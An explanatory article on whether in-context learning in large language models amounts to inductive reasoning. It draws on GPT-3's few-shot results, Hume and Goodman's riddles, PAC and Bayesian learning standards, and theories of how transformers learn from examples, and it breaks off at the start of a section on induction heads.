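# In-context learning as inductive reasoning, and its limits on tasks that need precise behaviour

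## What are in-context learning and inductive reasoning?

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to do a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. For example, if a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations and then one more English word, the model will usually translate that word into French. Inductive reasoning, or induction, is inference from particular cases to a general rule. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen many ravens, all of them black, concludes that ravens are black. The two look alike because both seem to produce something general from a limited number of cases. Researchers have argued since 2020 about how far the similarity extends, which matters most for tasks where a nearly correct output is useless.

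### How a model answers from its prompt

A language model works on tokens, the words and pieces of words into which software splits a text. For any sequence of tokens, the model computes how probable each token in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write the general form as

o = g(x₀, x₁, …, xₘ; θ)

where the x's are the input tokens, g is the neural network and o is its output, in this case the probabilities over the vocabulary. The symbol θ stands for the parameters, or weights, the stored numbers that fix what the network computes. To get a longer text, a program picks one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

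Pre-training sets the weights θ. The network predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and training software adjusts θ to make the actual tokens more probable. There are then two ways to use the model for a particular task. Fine-tuning adjusts θ further, using labelled examples of the task. Prompting leaves θ fixed and changes only the x's. The user writes a text, called the prompt, and takes the model's continuation as the answer.

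A demonstration is one worked input-output pair in the prompt. The network processes demonstrations like any other input, so answering from them changes its activations but not its weights. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes from θ and the prompt while it runs. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes in-context learning, which adapts behaviour through activations, from fine-tuning, which updates parameters. If the user deletes the demonstrations and starts afresh, they have no effect on the next answer.

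### Few-shot prompting and the GPT-3 paper

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, popularised the term "in-context learning". At the time, getting a good score on a language task usually meant fine-tuning a model on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. An earlier attempt to do without these examples had reached only 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any previous non-sparse language model, on the hypothesis that in-context learning would improve with size.

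Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 under three conditions, all without weight updates. The zero-shot prompt contained an instruction and no demonstrations, the one-shot prompt contained a single demonstration, and the few-shot prompt contained as many as would fit in the context window, the longest input the model can take. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens, which typically left room for 10 to 100 demonstrations. Context windows are now far longer, and researchers use "few-shot" for a handful of demonstrations and "many-shot" for dozens to thousands, which would include the upper end of GPT-3's range.

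On four of the paper's tests GPT-3 scored as follows, in per cent correct:

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

Rising scores may not mean that a model has learned a rule, as LAMBADA illustrates. The missing word in this test always ends the sentence, but a language model cannot tell this from the passage, so it also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank items, and GPT-3 supplied single closing words after several demonstrations, though one was not enough. The one-shot score was lower than the zero-shot score, but the zero-shot test used a different format, so the two are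 not directly comparable. The demonstrations seem mainly to have shown GPT-3 what form the answer should take, while its ability to finish a sentence sensibly came from pre-training.

Other tasks in the paper are harder to explain that way. The experimenters invented several that the training text was unlikely to contain, such as removing random symbols from a word, unscrambling letters, or using a made-up word after seeing it defined once. On symbol removal, accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, and rose more steeply for larger models. But even with a few demonstrations, GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.

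The paper deliberately left the interpretation open. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues explain that their terms are meant to be neutral on whether the model learns new tasks from scratch or recognises patterns from training. Their discussion of limitations describes a spectrum of possibilities. At one end, the training text contained demonstrations just like those in the test. Further along, the model recognises a known task in a new format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the far end, it learns an entirely new skill. They guessed that unscrambling words was closer to a new skill, and that translation must come from pre-training. They added that nobody is sure what humans learn from scratch either.

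Few-shot prompting is less central to everyday use than it was in 2020, because developers now train models to follow plain instructions. It remains a standard way to evaluate models without that further training, according to Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, and it can still improve the results of models with it. For models of genomes or proteins, which can't understand instructions, they regard demonstrations as the only way to set a task without changing the weights.

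The GPT-3 experiments used direct answering, where the model answers without first writing out any reasoning. In chain-of-thought, the model writes out reasoning steps before it answers. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes two ways to elicit this, either with demonstrations that include the intermediate steps or with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". A reasoning model needs neither, because its developers have trained it to write long chains of thought before answering. de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, left reasoning models such as o3-mini out of his tests because an experimenter cannot control their built-in chain-of-thought. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the extra reasoning steps can make induction worse.

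### Induction, deduction and precise tasks

In a valid deduction the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. If all ravens are black and this bird is a raven, it is black, and no further fact about birds will upset the inference while the premises stand. An inductive conclusion goes beyond its premises, so it is at best probable, and more information can weaken it. A survey of reasoning in language models, *Beyond Accuracy* (2024), gives a neat case. Suppose crows and peacocks share some property. That is a reason to think that all birds have it. Suppose rabbits turn out to have it as well. People now find the argument about birds weaker, presumably because the property no longer looks like anything to do with birds. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, models of 2022 and 2023, struggled with this. (Mathematical induction, despite the name, is a method of proof and therefore deductive.)

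Breslow and colleagues define in-context learning as "few-shot function induction". Let f be a fixed function from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of outputs. The prompt contains n pairs (I₁, O₁), …, (Iₙ, Oₙ), where each Oᵢ = f(Iᵢ), followed by a new input Iₙ₊₁. The model succeeds if its output is f(Iₙ₊₁). It has no description of f and cannot request the value of f on inputs it chooses. This definition is narrower than the everyday use of the term, which also covers tasks set by instruction. Success depends only on the output, so the model does not have to state the rule.

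Rule application means working out what a known rule gives for a new input. It is deductive because the rule and the input determine the output. For example, one of the functions that Breslow and colleagues use reverses a string of eight binary digits, so the input 10110101 gives 10101101.

Reversal is also a precise task, with a definite rule and a single correct output, so an answer with seven of eight digits correct is still wrong. By contrast, many different summaries of a news article are acceptable, and a slightly clumsy one is still useful. Some precise tasks have only two possible answers. One of de Wynter's is to decide whether a binary string contains an even number of zeros, and miscounting a single digit gives the wrong answer.

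### One example, three steps

Take a prompt with two demonstrations:

- [2, 5, 9] gives 2
- [1, 8, 4] gives 1

"Take the first item" fits both. So does "take the smallest". Now add a third:

- [6, 3, 7] gives 6

The smallest item in that list is 3, so the rule can't be "take the smallest", but "take the first item" still fits. By that rule, the answer for the new input [8, 2, 5] should be 8.

Reaching an answer from demonstrations by reasoning takes three steps: proposing candidate rules, choosing among them, and applying the chosen rule. The demonstrations don't list the candidates, so the model has to come up with them. Choosing means checking each candidate against the demonstrations and discarding those that fail. The first two steps together are induction, and the third is deduction.

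A model could fail at any of these steps. It might never come up with the rule "take the first item". It might consider both candidate rules but give the third demonstration too little weight, in which case it would answer 2. Or it might find the right rule but apply it incorrectly, which is unlikely with "take the first item" but quite likely with, say, "reverse the list" and a list of sixty numbers. *Beyond Accuracy* describes models that could produce general rules but frequently made mistakes in applying them. A score for final answers doesn't distinguish between these failures, so an experimenter who wants to study induction has to test the steps separately.

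The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made a similar division more than a century ago, and *From Reasoning to Learning*, a survey of rule learning with language models, uses it as its framework. Peirce called forming a hypothesis "abduction" and working out its consequences "deduction". In his later writings, he used "induction" only for testing the hypothesis against cases. Work on in-context learning mostly uses "induction" more loosely, to cover both proposing hypotheses and choosing among them.

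The three demonstrations fit the rule "take the first item", but they also fit "take the first item if it is below 7, and otherwise the last", which gives 5 for [8, 2, 5]. Any finite set of demonstrations fits infinitely many rules, so a rule can be identified only relative to a set of allowed alternatives. If the only candidates are "first" and "smallest", for example, the third demonstration is enough to decide between them. An experimenter who ignores this may mark a model wrong for an answer that fits everything in the prompt.

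To guard against this, Breslow and colleagues require that any function in their set that agrees with f on the demonstrations also agrees with f on the next input, with high probability. For their 100 transformations of eight-digit binary strings, they calculate that the chance of an ambiguous case is at most 1% once there are eight demonstrations. This condition is weaker than requiring the demonstrations to identify the rule. For example, after only the first two demonstrations above, the rule could still be "first" or "smallest", but both give 3 for the new input [3, 7, 4].

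### The dispute

Suppose a model sees the three demonstrations and answers 8. On one view, it has inferred a rule from the demonstrations, possibly one it never met in training, and applied it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe language models as able to learn new patterns while they run. On the opposing view, the demonstrations only help the model identify a task it already knows, or provide surface regularities, such as the format and the most common answers, that are often enough for it to perform adequately. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, conclude from a mathematical model that in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it". Niu, Dutta and colleagues, in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, describe the two extremes of the debate as memorisation of vast amounts of data and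 a genuine symbolic algorithm.

Part of the disagreement is over what "learning" means. The researcher Sewon Min, interviewed for The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, said that if learning means gaining a new intrinsic ability, it has to involve weight updates, which rules out in-context learning by definition. De Wynter uses a definition from learning theory, which requires a learner to keep its error low even on inputs drawn from a different distribution than its examples, and concludes that in-context learning meets the formal definition but is not robust. Inductive reasoning doesn't require gaining a new ability. A person who has known since childhood what "first" and "smallest" mean still reasons inductively when using examples to decide which one applies, and a model that used the third demonstration to select a familiar rule would be doing the same choosing step. It is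 harder to settle whether a model can do the proposing step, by arriving at a rule that its training did not already supply, and whether it used any rule at all to produce the answer 8.

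## What would show that a model is reasoning inductively?

What counts as evidence of inductive reasoning depends on the standard. In learning theory, a learner succeeds if it makes few errors on new cases. On a Bayesian view, it should revise its beliefs about the possible rules as evidence comes in. A more psychological standard is that it should have a rule it can state, reuse and transfer. A model could meet one of these standards and fail another. All three face the old problem that any finite set of examples fits more than one rule.

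### Hume's problem and Goodman's riddle

David Hume published the classic argument about induction in 1739, and Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs it with Hume's own example. Bread of a certain appearance has always nourished us, so we expect the next piece to nourish us too. A demonstrative argument, one whose conclusion cannot be denied without contradiction, cannot support this expectation, because the next piece could be poisonous without contradiction. An argument from experience would have to assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which is the assumption that needs support. Hume concluded that the expectation comes from custom, or habit. Philosophers still dispute whether he was right, and some have tried to prove that the conclusion of a good induction is at least probable.

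Suppose we grant that the future resembles the past. In the 1950s Nelson Goodman pointed out that we still don't know in what respect it does. His example uses an invented word, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines as follows. Fix some future time t. A thing is grue if and only if either

- someone examines it before t and it is green, or
- nobody examines it before t and it is blue.

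Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first hypothesis implies that an emerald first examined after time t will be green, while the second implies that it will be blue.

Whether the definition of a colour word has to mention a time depends on which colour words a speaker starts with. We need a time to define "grue", but Goodman also defined "bleen", with the colours swapped. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a time to define "green": a thing is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. The time in its definition therefore doesn't show that "grue" is artificial, and nothing in the grammar or logic of the two vocabularies favours ours. Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people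 have used it in many more past generalisations. That describes how we choose between the hypotheses, and he thought nobody could ask for more than that description.

The odd rule from earlier, "take the first item if it is below 7, and otherwise the last", is like grue because it matches "take the first item" on every demonstration in the prompt but differs from it on some later lists.

### Why every learner needs a prior preference

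Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give the example of a learner predicting which bowls of oatmeal are tasty. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which gives eight kinds. Suppose that these features determine whether a bowl is tasty, and that the learner has tasted six of the eight kinds. There are four ways to label the other two. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about both kinds in one case, one kind in two cases, and neither kind in the last, so on average it does no better than guessing at random.

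David Wolpert, who proved general results of this kind in the 1990s, took them to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this reading because the average gives every labelling the same weight, which amounts to assuming that old cases carry no information about new ones. They defend the weaker conclusion that for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove a quantitative version. For any algorithm that learns yes/no labels from a sample smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a task that some rule labels perfectly, but on which the algorithm's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

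Every successful learner has an inductive bias, a preference among rules that does not come from the examples. In many standard methods, the user supplies this bias explicitly by choosing the set of rules the algorithm can pick from. In in-context learning, it has to come from the model's weights and architecture, plus any instructions in the prompt. Showing that a model relies on what it learned in pre-training therefore does not alone count against induction, because a learner without an inductive bias could not do induction at all.

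### Low error on new cases

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) starts from skills that people have learned but find hard to put into words, such as recognising a table. It defines learning by how well the learner ends up performing and how much computation it needs. Valiant's definition had one parameter, where textbooks now use two, and allowed errors in only one direction. The modern version is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

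For yes/no labels, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David define it as follows. Let H be a set of rules, D a probability distribution over inputs, and f the true labelling, which some rule in H matches. The learner receives m inputs drawn independently from D, each with its correct label, and returns a function h. The error of h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh input from the same D:

L(h) = P[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D

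The set H is PAC learnable if some algorithm has the following property. For every ε and δ between 0 and 1 there is a sample size, depending only on ε and δ, such that for every D and every such f, at least that many examples give

P[L(h) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most ε. The δ allows for an unlucky sample, such as one that repeats the same input many times. The ε allows for details of f that a finite sample will miss. The learner is not given D or f, but the training and test inputs both come from D.

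If H is finite, the learner can return any rule in H that fits all the examples. A rule whose error is above ε fits a random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ once m reaches ln(|H|/δ)/ε. With 100 rules and both ε and δ at 5%, 153 examples are enough even in the worst case. Far fewer are enough when the rules disagree on many inputs, which is consistent with the eight demonstrations that Breslow and colleagues found sufficient for their 100 transformations.

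The definition can be too loose for tasks that need precise behaviour, because it averages error over inputs. A rule h can satisfy it and still be wrong on rare inputs. If the inputs are the 256 eight-digit binary strings, all equally likely, h is guaranteed to be correct on every string only if ε is below 1/256.

The guarantee also covers only inputs drawn from D. Suppose D produces only lists in ascending order. "Take the first item" and "take the smallest item" then give the same answer on every list from D, so a learner that returns "smallest" when the true rule is "first" has an error of zero. It will still fail on any list that doesn't begin with its smallest item. De Wynter's adaptation of PAC, unlike the standard definition, also covers inputs outside D. Vapnik, in *Crucial questions of theory*, distinguishes identifying an unknown function, which he calls the main goal of classical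 statistics, from imitating it, the goal of his own learning theory. PAC learning is imitation in this sense. Valiant contrasted his approach with the traditional picture of learning as "inducing" a general rule from insufficient information.

### Revising beliefs about rules

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each candidate rule h, the prior P(h), and revises it by Bayes' theorem:

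P(h | data) ∝ P(data | h) × P(h)

The likelihood, P(data | h), is the probability of the observed outputs if h is the true rule. The learner predicts by averaging the predictions of all the candidate rules, weighting each by its revised probability.

Suppose that, before seeing any lists, a learner gives probability 0.50 to "first", 0.45 to "smallest" and 0.05 to "first if below 7, otherwise last". All three rules fit [2, 5, 9] → 2 and [1, 8, 4] → 1, so these demonstrations leave the probabilities unchanged. Then [6, 3, 7] → 6 rules out "smallest", and the probabilities of the other two rise in proportion, to about 0.91 and 0.09. For the new list [8, 2, 5], the learner therefore gives 8 a probability of about 0.91 and 5 a probability of about 0.09. More lists that begin with a number below 7 will never shift these figures, because the two remaining rules have equal likelihoods on such lists.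 Only the prior can separate them, as is also true of green and grue until t.

Where should the prior come from? Ray Solomonoff's answer, in the 1960s, was simplicity, which he measured by the length of computer programs. Imagine a universal computer U, one that can run any program, with random bits as its input. The probability that its output begins with a sequence x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum runs over the inputs p that make U print a sequence beginning with x and have no superfluous bits at the end, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a rule that takes 20 more bits to write starts out about a million times less probable. The probability that the next symbol is b is M(xb)/M(x). If the data come from any computable probability law, these predictions converge on the correct ones, and the expected sum of squared errors is finite even over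 an infinite sequence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a similar reply to the no-free-lunch theorems, arguing that induction provably works if the learner picks the simplest theory that fits and the world has some structure to find.

Solomonoff's prior is an ideal that no computer can calculate exactly, because doing so would require knowing which programs will eventually print x, and there is no general method for finding that out. It also doesn't fully solve Goodman's problem, because the length of a program depends on the choice of computer, U, and "grue" is shorter than "green" on some computers. Changing U alters the lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which usually matters little over a million observations but could easily matter over three demonstrations.

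Several theories of in-context learning apply the Bayesian standard to language models. An experimenter who does this has to fix the prior in advance. Otherwise the standard tests nothing, because any answers that some rule could produce are correct under some prior.

### Holding a rule

The Bayesian learner above kept two rules, with probabilities 0.91 and 0.09, and could continue indefinitely without settling on one. By contrast, a person who works out "take the first item" can usually state the rule, apply it a week later to a list of sixty numbers, and see how to apply it to a list of words. On the psychological standard, a learner has induced a rule if it holds the rule in a form that allows all of this.

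Goodman's work suggests that another sign is being able to say what would have happened in a different case. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is evidence that all copper does, and we would also say that a wooden spoon would conduct if it were copper. But finding that one man in a room is a third son is no evidence that every man there is. Even if they all were, it would not follow that another man would be a third son if he were in the room. A model that treats "take the first item" as a rule, and not as a coincidence in the prompt, should be able to work out what the output would have been if the list had started with 4.

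Stating the rule is probably the least reliable of these signs. Valiant's example of the table shows that people can have a general skill without being able to describe it, and a learner may state a correct rule but get its answers another way. Reuse and transfer are harder to achieve without using the rule.

### Transduction

Transduction means predicting new cases from old ones without forming a general rule. *Learning by Transduction* (2013) defines it as "inference from particular to particular", and *Hedging predictions in machine learning* describes it as a short cut that skips both inducing a rule and applying it. Chapelle, Vapnik and Weston argue that if a learner has limited data and needs a function's value at only a few points, estimating the function at every point means solving a more general problem than necessary.

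The nearest-neighbour method stores its examples and gives each new input the label of the most similar one. Suppose the inputs are temperatures in Celsius and the correct label is "yes" from 37.2 degrees upwards. Once the method has examples of both labels, it can go wrong only between 37.2 and the midpoint of the two closest stored temperatures on either side of the cutoff. As examples accumulate, new temperatures seldom fall in that gap. For any distribution of temperatures and any cutoff, ln(2/δ)/ε examples are enough to keep the error rate at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε and δ both at 5%, that is 74 examples.

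This learner meets the PAC standard for cutoffs but fails the psychological standard, because it hasn't stored the cutoff of 37.2 and can't report it. If the new temperatures are in Fahrenheit, it will compare them with its Celsius examples and label almost all of them "yes". A learner that held the rule and knew the conversion would only need to convert the cutoff.

Transductive methods can also carry guarantees. *Hedging predictions* describes a nearest-neighbour method that attaches a confidence level to each prediction and can give several labels when the prediction is uncertain. On 9,298 handwritten digits, at a confidence level of 97.5%, about 2.5% of its predictions were errors and about 3% contained more than one digit. The error rate matched what the theory predicts for examples drawn independently from one distribution. A method can therefore have a low, and even a controlled, error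 rate without an explicit rule.

The boundary is less sharp than the example suggests. *Hedging predictions* points out that a method that gives a prediction for any possible input defines a rule, at least implicitly, and that the remaining difference is whether the learner extracts and stores it. The function h in the PAC definition can be an implicit rule of this kind, which is why nearest neighbour can meet that definition. A language model that copies the output of the most similar demonstration would be doing much the same.

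Philosophers would often call an inference from past cases to a new one induction, even if it involves no general law. Hume's inference, for example, goes from past pieces of bread to the next piece, and Henderson counts it as inductive. The version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* before Henderson's describes the dictionary definition of induction, from particular instances to a general law, as outdated and too narrow. There is little doubt that in-context learning is inductive in the broad sense. The substantive disagreement is about whether it is inductive in the narrow sense, which requires the learner to arrive at a rule.

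### Identifiability

A rule is identifiable if the demonstrations are enough to single it out from the allowed alternatives. This depends on which demonstrations the prompt contains, and a large number of them doesn't guarantee it. If the alternatives are "first", "last", "smallest" and "largest", the single demonstration [6, 3, 7] → 6 leaves only "first". A thousand ascending lists, each with its first item as the output, would leave both "first" and "smallest".

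Without identifiability, both high and low scores are hard to interpret. In the oatmeal example, suppose the experimenter expects one labelling of the two untasted bowls. A learner could give a different labelling without misreading the evidence, since all four fit it, or give the expected one because it finds the same rule natural as the experimenter does. In Bayesian terms, the surviving rules have equal likelihoods, so the score measures how closely the learner's prior matches the experimenter's. That can be useful to know, but it is little help in understanding what the model does with evidence.

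The model may also be considering rules that are not on the experimenter's list. The demonstration [6, 3, 7] → 6 singles out one of the four rules above, but it also fits "take the middle value", because 6 lies between 3 and 7. The experimenter can state the allowed rules in the prompt, add demonstrations that rule out likely alternatives, or accept any answer that follows from an allowed rule that fits the demonstrations. Grue-like alternatives will always remain unless the experimenter excludes them or the demonstrations cover every possible input, leaving nothing to predict.

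A rule can be very hard to find even when the examples are enough to identify it. Valiant noted that if good ciphers exist, some functions that are easy to compute cannot be learned in any feasible number of steps. Enough examples might single out a cipher's key, but no practical search would find it. A model that fails on an identifiable rule may therefore have failed to come up with the rule, even if it would have recognised it.

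### What to look for under each standard

- For PAC learning, an experimenter draws many sets of demonstrations and tests the model on fresh inputs from the same distribution. In at least a share 1 − δ of the sets, its error should be at most ε.
- For Bayesian updating, the experimenter fixes the candidate rules and the prior first, then compares the model's probabilities for each possible output with the calculated ones. A demonstration that rules out a leading candidate should move them, and one that every candidate predicts equally well should not.
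- For the psychological standard, the demonstrations have to make the rule identifiable. The model should then state a rule that fits them, give answers that agree with it on unfamiliar inputs such as much longer lists, and carry it over to new material.

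## How can next-word prediction infer a rule from examples?

Pre-training only teaches a model to predict the next token, without directly training it to infer rules. The strongest argument that models infer rules anyway is that identifying a text's hidden source helps predict what comes next. For example, a model that recognises a page as part of a biography, a price list or a table of verb forms will predict the rest of it much better. In a prompt with demonstrations, the hidden source is the rule that links inputs to outputs.

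### Averaging over possible rules

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) turns this argument into a mathematical model. The model assumes that each training document is generated by drawing a concept h with probability p(h), then drawing a sequence of tokens from a distribution that depends on h. One concept might produce short biographies that give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. The document doesn't state its concept, so a network's only evidence of it is the tokens so far.

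Training minimises the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. This average is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true conditional probabilities p. Let D be the demonstrations in a prompt, x the new input and y a possible output. By the rules of probability,

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, h) × p(h | D)

where the sum runs over all the concepts, which here play the part of rules. (This form assumes that x alone is no evidence about the rule, and that the demonstrations affect y only through the rule.) This is how the Bayesian learner described earlier predicts, with weights p(h | D) that come from Bayes' theorem. A network that predicted such documents perfectly would therefore give the same answers as that learner, even if no part of it represented a rule.

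More demonstrations make the weights concentrate on one rule. Let h* be the rule behind the prompt and h another rule. After n demonstrations, the likelihood of h divided by that of h* is exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration. If h predicts the demonstrations worse than h* on average, r is negative and the ratio shrinks exponentially with n. For example, if h gives each demonstration half the probability that h* does, its likelihood after ten demonstrations is 1/1,024 that of h*.

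Prompts don't look like training documents, which complicates the inference. Xie and colleagues give the example of a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", to which GPT-3's most probable continuation is "Polish". A real biography is more likely to go from Einstein's nationality to his occupation than to Gandhi. Such jumps are improbable under every concept, so they distort the weights on the concepts. Xie and colleagues proved that the predictor still reaches the lowest possible error, in the limit of many demonstrations, if the information each demonstration gives about the concept outweighs the distortion from the jumps. Longer demonstrations help because the input tokens are also evidence about the concept.

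The proof assumes that the network fits its training distribution exactly, and that each concept is a hidden Markov model, a simple random process in which an unseen state changes from token to token. It also assumes that the prompt's concept is one of those that generated the training documents. So the theory covers how a network chooses among rules, but not how it comes up with a new one or which rules pre-training makes available.

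Xie and colleagues also built a small artificial dataset with this structure. Transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) and LSTMs, an older type, both learned in context when trained on it. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, and in-context learning depended on the hidden concepts in the training data. The theory does not cover some of the results. Larger networks did better in context than smaller ones that predicted the training text equally well, and in some settings networks did better with no demonstrations than with a few. The order of the demonstrations also mattered, although a learner that treats them as independent draws from one source would ignore their order.

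### Why a narrower rule can win

Suppose a program picks numbers at random from all those between 1 and 100 that fit some rule, and it prints 2, 4 and 8. "Even numbers" fits, and so does "powers of two above 1". There are 50 even numbers in the range but only six such powers of two: 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. If the program can pick the same number more than once, the likelihoods are

- even numbers: (1/50)³ = 1/125,000
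- powers of two above 1: (1/6)³ = 1/216

With equal priors, the odds in favour of the narrower rule are (50/6)³, or about 579 to 1. The learner should then give a probability of about 0.998 to "powers of two above 1" and 0.002 to "even numbers". It should be certain that 16 fits the program's rule, since 16 fits both candidates, but it should give 10 a probability of only 0.002. Even a learner that initially considered "even numbers" 100 times more probable should now prefer the powers of two by almost 6 to 1. With equal priors, the number 2 alone would have given odds of only about 8 to 1.

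Three examples that are all powers of two fit both "even numbers" and "powers of two". They favour "powers of two" because three random even numbers would rarely all be powers of two. Psychologists use the term "size principle" for this preference for the smallest set that fits the examples.

The size principle depends on how the examples were chosen. If a person instead picked 2, 4 and 8 without regard to the rule, and the program answered "yes" to each, both rules would predict those answers with certainty, so the evidence would favour neither. The experimenter usually picks the inputs for demonstrations in a prompt this way, independently of the rule. That is why "take the first item" and its grue-like rival had equal likelihoods in the earlier example.

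### Small transformers trained to learn from examples

The Bayesian argument is about an ideal predictor. Researchers have trained small transformers from scratch, only on demonstrations, to find out what real ones can learn to do.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for every token position, and updates these vectors layer by layer. Components called attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head gives a weight to every position up to that point and passes on a weighted sum of information from them. The head "attends" to the positions with high weights.

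Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on sequences of numbers. Each prompt had its own rule, a linear function f(x) = w·x, where x is a list of 20 numbers and w is a list of 20 coefficients drawn at random for that prompt. The product w·x multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results. The prompt gave x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on, and the network had to predict each output from its input and the earlier pairs.

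Twenty demonstrations determine w, because they give 20 equations in 20 unknowns. Least squares, the standard method for fitting such functions, therefore reaches zero error after 20 demonstrations. The transformer's squared error, divided by 20, was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40. After 40, its predictions were typically off by about 0.11, on outputs whose typical size is about 4.5. This is an excellent approximation, but it would not count as correct on a task that needs precise answers.

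The transformer could not have done this by looking up a function from its training data. It was trained on 32 million lists of coefficients, but the best match among them would have given an error of about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues used only 10,000 lists in training, the transformer's error stayed similar, while the best match would have given an error of about 0.5. The transformer also remained fairly accurate when the demonstrations and the new input came from different regions. It had evidently learned a procedure for fitting linear functions, including ones that were not in its training data.

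The same design worked for harder classes of functions, with a separate transformer for each class. Functions in one class used only three of the 20 input numbers. Another class consisted of small neural networks, and a third of decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes/no questions. With 100 demonstrations, the transformer for decision trees could predict the outputs of unfamiliar trees, and it did better than two standard algorithms for learning decision trees.

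By the low-error standard, this is strong evidence that a transformer can learn from examples. But training had already narrowed the candidates to a single class of functions. The network trained on linear functions had to infer which linear function produced the examples, but not whether the rule was linear.

How can a network fit a function while its own weights stay fixed? Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that attention can do the same calculation as gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. Gradient descent starts with a guess at w, measures the error on the examples, and changes w a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Suppose the guess is w = 0 and the error is the average of ½(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² over n examples. One step of size η gives

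w = (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction for a new input x is then

w·x = (η/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

The right-hand side is now a weighted sum of the demonstrated outputs yᵢ and no longer contains w. Each weight depends on how well the demonstrated input xᵢ aligns with the new input x. An attention head can compute sums of this form, so a single layer can produce the same prediction as one step of gradient descent without storing a new w.

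If the rule is y = 3x, the demonstrations are 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, and the new input is 4, the sum is 3×(1×4) + 6×(2×4) = 60. With η = 0.4 and n = 2, this gives the correct prediction, 0.2 × 60 = 12. But if the demonstrations are 1 → 3 and 3 → 9, the sum is 120 and the prediction is 24, twice the correct value. A single step with a fixed step size is accurate only for some sets of demonstrations. A deeper network can take several steps, and von Oswald and colleagues found that trained multi-layer networks improved on plain gradient descent by adjusting the steps.

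The team also trained a single layer on random linear functions to see whether it would learn this method by itself. The trained layer's predictions were almost identical to those of gradient descent, and its weights matched the hand-built ones after adjusting for differences of scale that don't affect the output. The layer was simpler than those in real language models because it left out the softmax, which turns a head's weights into positive numbers that add up to one. The team expected their findings to explain "a limited part of a complex process".

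Networks like these train on the same kind of prompt later used to test them, whereas a language model trains on ordinary text. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argues that results from such networks are therefore weak evidence about language models. The hand-built layer would require more than 99.99% of the entries in some of LLaMA-7B's weight matrices to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. The layer also contains the factor 1/n, which would have to change with the number of demonstrations.

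Shen and colleagues' most direct evidence is that LLaMA-7B's output probabilities changed when they put the same eight demonstrations in ten different orders, whereas gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent "remains an open hypothesis" for real language models. The order effects rule out an exact match with this form of gradient descent, but the model could still be using a rougher learning procedure that is sensitive to order.

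### Induction heads

Researchers have also looked for mechanisms inside models trained on ordinary text. The best known is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed as the source of most in-context learning. Suppose each name is one token, and a text mentions "Marta Kowal" and later "Marta" again.

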